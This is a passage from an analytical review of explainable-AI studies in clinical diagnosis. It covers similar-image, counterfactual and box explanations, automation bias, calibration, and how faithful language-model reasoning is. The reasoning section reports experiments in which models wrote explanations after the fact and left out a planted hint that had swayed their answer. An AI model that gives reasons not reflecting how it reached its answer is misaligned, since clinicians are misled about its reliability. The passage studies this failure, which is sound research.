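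Similar images can mislead clinicians, depending on which ones the software shows. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed only similar images that had the same diagnosis as the model's prediction. Suppose the ten images closest to a patient's mole are six melanomas and four harmless moles. A clinician who sees all ten will realise that the case is borderline. If the software shows only the six melanomas, a wrong prediction of melanoma will look well supported.

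A prototype network, such as the Oxford fetal-age model, makes its prediction by comparing an image with prototypes and adding up the weighted similarity scores. If an X-ray matches one pneumonia prototype at 0.9 with a weight of 2, and another at 0.3 with a weight of 1, the pneumonia score is 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. By contrast, similar cases that software looks up after the prediction may have played no part in it.

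### How software finds a counterfactual

*Imaginative Thought*, a 2026 review, illustrates counterfactual explanations with a bank customer who would have received a loan if they had asked for $2,000 less. Researchers have written several hundred algorithms that generate such explanations.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) give a counterfactual explanation for a ward patient whom their model placed in the top 5% for risk of dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours. The model would have placed the patient below that threshold if they had had a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen support.

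The search has to balance two aims, flipping the prediction and staying close to the real patient. Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, give the usual objective, which comes from Wachter and colleagues. The software minimises

hinge(*f*(*x′*), *y′*) + *λ*‖*x′* − *x*‖²

where *x* is the patient's record, *x′* the altered record, *f* the model and *y′* the prediction that the software is trying to reach. The hinge term is a penalty that falls to zero once the prediction has flipped. The other term is the squared distance between the two records, and *λ* sets how much that distance counts. If *λ* is too high, the software may settle on a record that is very close to the patient's but doesn't flip the prediction.

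Suppose a simpler tool gives one point for every 2 breaths per minute above 12 and one for every 10 heartbeats per minute above 60, and raises an alert above 10 points. A patient with 28 breaths and 110 heartbeats per minute scores 8 + 5 = 13, so a counterfactual has to remove three points to cancel the alert. To compare changes in breathing and heart rate, the software divides each change by a typical difference between patients, say 4 breaths or 20 beats per minute.

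| Change that removes the alert | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Breathing from 28 to 22 | (6/4)² = 2.25 |
| Heart rate from 110 to 80 | (30/20)² = 2.25 |
| Breathing to 25 and heart rate to 95 | (3/4)² + (15/20)² = 1.13 |

All three changes work, so there is no single correct counterfactual for this patient. The objective favours the combined change because squaring penalises one large change more than two small ones. With dozens of features, it can produce a counterfactual that alters nearly all of them slightly, which would be of little use on a ward. Many methods therefore also limit the number of features that change.

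The altered record should be plausible too. Brown and colleagues' software replaces a patient's measurements with those of other patients, so each new value is realistic, but the combination may not be.

### What a valid counterfactual leaves open

A counterfactual is valid if it flips the model's prediction, but making the same change in a patient may not treat the disease. In the example from Brown and colleagues, turning down the patient's oxygen would lower the predicted risk, presumably because sicker patients in the training data received more oxygen, but it could seriously harm the patient. Likewise, a drug that slows the heart would lower the predicted risk without treating the infection that made the heart race.

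*From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics*, a review of prediction in pregnancy, warns that feature scores don't prove what would change the outcome either. Clinicians are probably more likely to mistake counterfactuals for such proof, because "the alert would disappear if the heart rate were 80" sounds like a treatment goal.

Like feature scores, a valid counterfactual doesn't show that the prediction is right, but it can expose a bad reason for it. If the age-based pneumonia model in the Michigan trial had received age as a number, the counterfactual for an 84-year-old might have been that the pneumonia rating would drop if the patient were 79. A doctor could reject that reason more easily than a heatmap highlighting the collarbones, because the lungs don't change suddenly at 80.

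### A breast-cancer test of validity and sparsity

Isa and colleagues tested a new search method on records from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public database of tumours. The method uses formal concept analysis, which groups patients by shared features, to choose which features to change. For 60 patients whom a model had classed as benign, it searched for counterfactuals, which are changes that would make the model class them as malignant. The researchers measured validity, the share of counterfactuals that flipped the prediction, and sparsity, the average number of features changed.

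| Method | Validity | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 2.4 |
| NICE | 100% | 11.9 |
| FACE | 100% | 55.7 |
| Wachter-style search | 98% | 61.6 |

Another method, DiCE, flipped the prediction only a third of the time. It still stayed closest to the original records on average, because its failed attempts had hardly changed them. A method can therefore score well on closeness even when it usually fails to flip the prediction.

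The new method has perfect validity by design because, if the search fails, the software copies features from the nearest "malignant" patient until the prediction flips. A simple final step, which undoes changes one at a time as long as the prediction stays flipped, does more to keep the explanations short than the formal concept analysis does. The average rose to 5.1 features without the final step, compared with 3.3 without the concept analysis.

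The labels are a bigger problem. Everyone in this part of the database had breast cancer, so "benign" here means lower-risk cancer. The researchers classed patients as high-risk if they had advanced-stage disease, affected lymph nodes, spread to other organs or a triple-negative tumour, which lacks three receptors that guide treatment. But they also list these facts among the model's inputs, so a counterfactual that adds an affected lymph node could flip the prediction simply because of how they defined high risk. The listed inputs also include whether the patient had died, which nobody can know at diagnosis. The paper also gives two sizes for the dataset, 312 and 500 patients.

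Isa and colleagues argue that valid, short counterfactuals are a foundation for calibrated reliance. A counterfactual that changes two or three features is easier to read than one that changes 60. But no clinicians took part in the study, so it can't show whether reading a counterfactual helps a doctor reject a wrong prediction.

### Boxes and typical examples on chest X-rays

The experiment behind RSNA's warning about bounding boxes also tested prototype explanations. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues published it in *Radiology* in 2024. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. About three-quarters were residents.

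Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated tool called ChestAId, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. They looked at each X-ray before opening the advice, then accepted, edited or rejected it. Some saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found the patient's image similar to it.

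| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes did clearly better than those who saw examples, by 7.5 points. The gap shrinks to 3.7 points without two of the eight X-rays, one showing a hiatus hernia and the other a broken rib. With correct advice about the rib, 64% of physicians who saw a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw an example. A box shows the physician where to look for the break, while an X-ray of another patient's broken rib does not.

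No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the gap could mean that boxes helped, that examples hurt, or both. The explanations were also unusually good, because three radiologists made them by hand to imitate a high-performing tool. Real tools may produce blurred heatmaps or retrieve poorly matched examples.

Physicians did badly with wrong advice whichever explanation they saw. The 2.5-point difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference because only 429 answers followed wrong advice, compared with 1,306 that followed correct advice. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a 95% range from about 11 points worse with boxes to about 6 points better, so boxes might make over-reliance considerably worse or slightly reduce it.

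#### Fast agreement as a measure of trust

Prinster's team also measured "simple trust", the agreement between a physician's final diagnosis and the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. If full agreement counts as about 100, a physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who does so after 40 seconds scores 2.5. Rejecting the advice gives a negative score, which is further below zero when the rejection is quick.

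Simple trust was higher with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was correct or wrong. The researchers describe it as roughly "reliance without verification". That is plausible for wrong advice, but speed alone doesn't prove it. A physician can check inside a box in a few seconds, while comparing two whole X-rays takes longer, so some of the fast agreement may have followed an adequate check.

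#### Opposite patterns for radiologists and other physicians

ChestAId also displayed a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The researchers picked it at random, so it didn't indicate whether the advice was right. But they matched the explanations to it, using tighter boxes and example X-rays more typical of the disease when the figure was 80% or more.

For cases in which the advice was correct, the table shows the odds ratio of a correct diagnosis with a box compared with an example.

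| | Low confidence (65–79%) | High confidence (80–94%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 (not significant) |
| Other physicians | 1.1 (not significant) | 5.1 |

Boxes had a significant advantage for radiologists only when the tool reported low confidence, and for other physicians only when it reported high confidence. Prinster's team suggest that non-radiologists are especially swayed by confident boxes, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of low-confidence examples. This is possible, but the reported confidence and the explanation changed together. Low-confidence examples were subtle X-rays, which radiologists may have found unconvincing regardless of the reported confidence. The pattern was also only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a tool around it.

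### Similar images in dermatology

Xu and colleagues ran the dermatology experiment in which clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. They also asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the model classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's output.

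| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |

Compared with the prediction alone, similar images added 2.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 2.4 points when it was wrong. The images seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors. The net effect was still slightly positive because the model was right so often. If it had been right only half the time, the gain and the loss would have roughly cancelled out. These differences are small, and the overall comparison between types of explanation was not statistically significant.

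Xu and colleagues suggest similar images as a safer explanation for the public than fluent written reasons, because they encourage people to compare actively. But wrong predictions reduced accuracy more among people who saw similar images than among those who saw a heatmap or no explanation. This may be partly because the researchers chose to retrieve only images that matched the prediction, and comparing a mole only with melanomas is unlikely to make anyone doubt a diagnosis of melanoma.

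### Who gains from an explanation

Experts have less to gain than others from AI advice, and the same may be true of explanations. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) annotated X-rays with arrows. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the 117 internal and emergency physicians and by 3.4 points among the 106 radiologists. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

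Arrows may help radiologists as well as non-specialists. The effects in the two groups differ by only about two points, and the researchers recruited fewer physicians than they planned. Radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time with arrows and advice labelled as AI. On the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed to help them considerably too.

A more serious limit is that the advice was always correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. Arrows that only made physicians more compliant would have produced the same result. The finding matters most for hospitals with no radiologist on duty at night, but any benefit there depends on the tool very rarely being wrong. Gaube and colleagues make the same point, and note that physicians in an earlier experiment with the same cases often failed to dismiss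 inaccurate advice.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether treatment would control patients' cancer, before and after seeing a model's output with SHAP scores. Their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. The share of positive cases they identified rose by similar amounts in both groups, 15 percentage points among the specialists and 13 among the others. Nobody saw the model's output without the scores, so the improvement may have come entirely from the model's prediction.

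The strongest claim that expertise protects against wrong AI advice comes from Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians hardly fell when the AI was wrong. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion. The physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for Xu's account, which may well be true. They had to name skin diseases from a photograph alone, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have over-relied on the AI without losing any accuracy.

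The same problem affects the comparison between medical students and physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among students than among physicians. But people who know little dermatology will rarely be right in those cases even if they ignore the AI. Their lack of knowledge would also explain why deferential participants scored lower before they saw any advice.

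Regular use of decision support doesn't seem to protect clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations either. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the clinicians in the chemotherapy experiment all used such software frequently, yet explanations made them more accepting of the AI's recommendations without helping them identify the wrong ones. In interviews, the clinicians differed over how much each of the four classes of explanation helped them calibrate their trust, depending partly on whether the interface fitted the limits and scope of their jobs.

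### What clinicians and patients prefer

Clinicians tend to prefer feature scores to counterfactuals. Most of the German cardiovascular professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed ranked feature scores first, and Brown and colleagues found a similar preference among 39 US nurses and physicians. These 39 participants reviewed five invented patients at high risk of deterioration and saw feature scores, a counterfactual and an if-then rule for each patient. On a scale from −2 to +2, their agreement that the explanation increased their trust was 0.54 for feature scores, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Eighteen of the 39 wanted several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals.

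Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five features that most indicated a high risk, before and after each explanation. Feature scores led to the most changes, an average of 0.81 per explanation, compared with 0.54 for counterfactuals. This shows that explanations influenced what clinicians thought, but not whether their rankings became more accurate, because the researchers had no correct ranking to compare them with. Participants also never had to decide whether an alert was right.

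Patients may want different explanations than clinicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals, which describe what could have made the result different. However, a patient who wants to know about causes is likely to take a counterfactual as advice about what to change, even though it describes only the model.

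These preferences do not show which explanation leads to better decisions, and clinicians' ratings may not either. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians were 7.5 points more accurate with boxes than with typical examples when the advice was correct, yet the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were. Their ratings would therefore have given a hospital little reason to choose the boxes.

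## Written reasoning from language models

When an AI system explains a diagnosis with a heatmap or a similar X-ray, the clinician has to work out how the image supports the diagnosis. A language model can write out the argument, which is easier to read and, in principle, easier to check. But the written argument may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### How a model produces its reasons

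A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The same process produces both a diagnosis and the reasons for it.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to work step by step before it answers. The steps become part of the text from which the model calculates its answer, so they can change the answer and often improve it. If the answer comes first, the written reasons can't have produced it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 for step-by-step diagnoses. The example they print starts with the diagnosis, an eye melanoma that has spread, and then gives six reasons.

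In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, one model classified the skin image, and a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for whatever the first had predicted. When the first model misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V matched the mole's features to the criteria for melanoma.

Users often don't see a language model's full reasoning. Products may hide it, show a smaller model's summary, or display only a label such as "analysing" (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*).

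### Testing whether the reasons produced the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. A model that diagnoses pneumonia might, for example, cite a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray as its reasons.

- Causal relevance: each cited reason matters, so replacing "fever" with "no fever" should affect the conclusion.
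- Causal dependence: the model reached the diagnosis through the cited reasons, and not because the referral letter already mentioned pneumonia.
- Completeness: the text includes everything that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the steps follow accepted standards of reasoning.

Soundness does not fit well with the other three, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would not be sound. Barez and colleagues partly concede this when they acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly.

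A reader can notice some failures in a language model's written reasoning but not others. In an example of the first kind, a model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct figure, 13, in a later step. Anyone reading closely would see the mismatch. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying digits, as children learn at school. Researchers who examined its internal calculation found that it had also relied on memorised approximate sums, which nobody could have known from the text.

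Despite such findings, researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 made claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful.

A model's stated reasons can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. To test whether the reasons caused the answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

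*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and supported each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as likely evidence that the models often justified their answers after the fact.

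A more innocent explanation is that when several findings point to the same diagnosis, each can be a real reason without being essential. One question described a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, pale skin and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. A good paediatrician who couldn't see the words "silver hair" would probably still pick that diagnosis from five options.

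Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing a quotation helped more often than it hurt, but this compares rates from groups of very different sizes, and average accuracy fell slightly. ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. The published figures imply that removals made about 5% of the correct answers wrong (nearly five answers) and corrected about a third of the incorrect ones (fewer than three).

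Their test with hints is more convincing because the researchers knew what changed the answers. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option for 74% to 85% of the questions, although they had answered 86% to 92% correctly without a hint. The hint almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations, and it appeared in about half of Claude's. A clinician who types a suspected diagnosis into the prompt could likewise get an argument for it that looks independent, though a suspicion is a weaker cue than a statement that an option is correct.

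Tests outside medicine gave similar results. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though they also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of answer options. In 2023, always putting the correct option in the same position cut older models' accuracy by as much as 36% on some tasks, but option order made little difference to the three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested.

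For *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), who are not the dermatology researchers, edited clinical details in exam questions. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, for example, one model still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

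This figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right to keep it. A concise explanation also needn't mention a patient's age if the age makes no difference. It is more telling that accuracy stayed about the same when the written steps were corrupted or when the models were asked to answer without any. However, most of the 11 models were small open ones, and the leading commercial models may behave differently.

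A language model can answer correctly and still give unfaithful reasons, meaning reasons that don't reflect how it reached the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in clinical questions, correct answers often came with less faithful reasons than incorrect ones. This may be because models recall the answers to familiar questions and need the written steps only for unfamiliar ones. The paper also warns that consistent answers and consensus can hide the problem, so a clinician who asks again and gets the same diagnosis learns little about the model's reasons for it.

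### What a clinician can check

A language model's written argument supports a diagnosis if its facts are true, its medical claims are correct and its conclusion follows, even if the model didn't use that argument to reach the diagnosis. Faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning matches the process the model used, matters more when someone wants to predict how the model will behave with the next patient.

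The melanoma example from Spitzer and colleagues shows what checking involves. A 59-year-old woman, blind in her right eye for several years, had a mass behind that eye and many masses in her liver. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue for diagnosis.

- **Facts about the patient.** GPT-4 listed the removal of the eye under the heading "Pathological Confirmation". The case description gives no result from the tissue. The diagnosis was right, but a clinician who relied on the heading would think that a laboratory had already confirmed it.
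- **Medical claims.** According to the text, surgeons often remove the eye in severe cases of ocular melanoma. A clinician can look this up.
- **The inference.** The text treats the masses as strong evidence of a cancer that began in the eye, and doesn't discuss whether a cancer from elsewhere could have spread to both places. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to list several diagnoses for the same patient, it put metastatic carcinoma first and noted that the mass near the eye could itself be a metastasis.

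A radiologist can't tell from the step-by-step text whether GPT-4 used the scan at all, because every imaging finding in the text also appears in the written case description. Clinicians also have to go back to the record to see which findings the text leaves out.

Readers may also judge an AI's written reasoning by the wrong features. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 expert trivia players working with AI teammates. Explanations that cited specific clues helped the players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the players tended to trust explanations with quotations and surface similarity, although coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that the AI was right. If clinicians do the same, they may trust an explanation too much because it quotes the patient's record.

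Researchers disagree about whether to show users a language model's written reasoning. Lack and colleagues want to discourage showing it. They argue that step-by-step prose resembles human thought, so people credit the model with understanding and then defer to it. By contrast, they say, the owner of a washing machine that displays inaccurate finishing times soon learns to discount them. Barez and colleagues would keep the text for communication and monitoring, but want separate tests of faithfulness before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

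The disagreement depends partly on whether people check what they read. Lack and colleagues present an argument without experimental evidence, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea that fluent text worsens automation bias as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it found. The dermatology experiment comes closer to testing it. When the AI was right, written reasons raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, 4.8 more than a prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points, 6.5 more than with a prediction alone. At those rates, adding written reasons improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

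The primary care physicians in the same experiment gained less from a prediction with written reasons (17.7 points) than from a prediction alone (25.8 points), though the difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues caution that their prompt may have made the text sound confident, so other prompts might have different effects.

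### The radiology experiment

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists in late 2025 to test the effect of written reasoning from language models. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, and each diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each consisted of a short description with one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses and had no time limit.

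The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and the rest to see one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The ranked list gave five diagnoses with a short justification for each. The step-by-step version gave one diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. The researchers kept the errors GPT-4 made and added none.

| | Plain answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step |
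|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Correct diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses overridden | 69–75% | 20–37% | 70% |

*Changes in accuracy are in percentage points. Ranges show how the rate varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.*

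Only the step-by-step version was significantly better than no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It was also 7.2 points better than the plain answer, but the interval for that difference is 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be close to zero. This comparison is between groups of 23 and 24 people, so it is less precise than a reader might expect from the experiment's 2,020 assessments.

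In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists overrode about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning, which is within the range for a plain answer. The study's figures therefore don't support its conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, when the alternative is a plain answer. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had been judging the advice by its reasons, they would presumably have done the opposite.

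The ranked list seems to have made errors harder to reject. The researchers suggest that physicians stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five seems complete. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list, so some radiologists could have corrected the error without looking beyond the list.

### How much of the gain came from better advice

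The format also changed how accurate the advice was. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. Radiologists should do better with more accurate advice, whatever its format.

One extra correct case in 20 could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. If radiologists got that case right 90% of the time with correct advice and never with wrong advice, the correct advice would add 4.5 points to their average. If half of them would have got it right despite wrong advice, it would add 2 points. The ranked list was at a bigger disadvantage, because its first diagnosis was right in only 13 cases.

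The researchers tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the plain-answer group's odds of a correct diagnosis. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the difference between these groups was no longer significant. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI.

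Spitzer and colleagues reasonably object that the second check discards the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Scores this high also suggest that GPT-4 was right in most of the remaining cases, so those cases would be a poor test of whether radiologists catch errors. In another analysis, which adjusted for differences such as experience and computer skills, the advantage over the plain answer was 7.0 points and was not significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.081).

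A hospital choosing among these three formats would still have reason to prefer step-by-step reasoning, because the advice in that format was more accurate and the explanation may also help. However, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so even the best group would have done better, on average, by copying its answers.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave physicians deliberately wrong advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations and could also use conventional resources.

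The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
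| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis in those cases by about 37 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The drop among those who looked at the wrong advice may therefore have been around 50 points.

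Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but part of it may reflect the absence of good advice. Suppose a physician diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone and 90% with correct advice. If the physician receives wrong advice and ignores it completely, accuracy will be 60%, a 30-point drop without any over-reliance. The actual drop looks too large for this to be the whole explanation, but because no group worked without AI, nobody can tell how much of it was over-reliance.

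The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. Unless nearly all of the drop came from losing good advice, bad advice still misled some physicians after 20 hours of training.

### Why the two results differ

The radiology experiment's results seem to support written reasoning and the Pakistani trial's seem to count against it, largely because the two studies made different comparisons. Spitzer and colleagues compared having no AI with having AI advice that was usually right, while Qazi and colleagues compared unaltered advice with advice that was wrong half the time.

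The radiologists also did much worse when the advice was wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, they were right at least 90% of the time when GPT-4 was right. When it was wrong, they were right at most 70% of the time, because they gave its wrong diagnosis in the other 30%. Some of that gap must reflect harder cases, but the gap still shows that the two sets of results are compatible.

Whether an error is the model's own or was planted may also affect how easily doctors catch it. A model's argument for its own wrong diagnosis may fit the findings badly, whereas someone who plants an error can make it fit. But a model's own errors tend to occur in particular cases, and those cases may also confuse doctors, which would make the errors harder to catch.

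The radiologists also worked in their own specialty with no time limit, while the physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case. Optional use could have reduced the measured harm because some physicians never saw the wrong advice, but those who chose to look may have been the least sure of their own diagnosis. A trial would have to vary one of these factors at a time to show which matters most.

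The 12.2-point gain for step-by-step reasoning is also more favourable than some earlier results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed well on its own.

Clinicians can't correct errors in AI advice that they don't notice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 141 of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with a misdirected assistant reported nothing unusual about it.

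### Checking when errors are rare

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the best models of late 2026, and clinicians using a better model will see fewer errors. Testing a newer model doesn't necessarily reproduce that lower error rate. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of accuracy cues with ChatGPT-5.1 but again planted errors in three of six cases.

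Checking a model's reasoning helps less when the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a clinician reads the reasons for 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and rejects half of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the correct ones.

| Model correct | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Correct after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 98 of 100 | 1 | about 10 | about 89 |

The clinician is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both rows, but checking helps slightly with the weaker model and does harm with the stronger one. With the stronger model, about ten of every eleven answers the clinician rejects are correct. To avoid lowering the model's accuracy, the clinician would have to reject no more than about 1% of its correct answers. The harm is smaller if a doubtful clinician orders another test or asks a colleague before overruling the model.

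Attention is another problem. A clinician reads five explanations for each error with the weaker model and 50 with the stronger one. After dozens of sensible explanations in a row, many people would probably start to skim. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, and many still followed the incorrect suggestions. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong can't show how clinicians respond to an error after 50 correct answers.

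Clinicians using a very accurate model may therefore do better to check its facts than to ask whether they would have reasoned the same way. Checking for wrong laboratory values or invented test results should cause few false alarms, because these are clearly errors. Clinicians can also look for relevant information the model didn't have, such as a finding from the physical examination or the herbal treatments that patients in Jordan often don't mention. Errors caused by missing information won't necessarily become rarer as models improve.

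## Confidence, uncertainty and past performance on similar cases

Clinicians shown heatmaps, similar cases or written reasons must still judge for themselves how likely an output is to be right. Software can also indicate this directly by showing a confidence figure, listing every plausible diagnosis, reporting how often it has been right for similar patients, or withholding advice. Each method depends on an estimate of the tool's reliability for the individual patient. That estimate may be wrong, and clinicians may misuse even an accurate one.

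### When 90% confidence is right only on average

Many models, deep-learning ones in particular, are poorly calibrated, so their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right, according to *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024). A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into groups by stated confidence, then compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

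ECE = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) × |accuracy*ᵢ* − confidence*ᵢ*|

Here *nᵢ* is the number of predictions in group *i*, and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

Suppose a tool reads 100 chest X-rays, reports 90% confidence on every one and is right on 90. All the predictions fall into one group, so the ECE is zero. But 20 of the X-rays came from portable machines, which staff wheel to the bedside when a patient is too ill to move.

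| X-rays | Correct | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 portable | 12 | 60% | 90% |
| 80 others | 78 | 97.5% | 90% |
| All 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |

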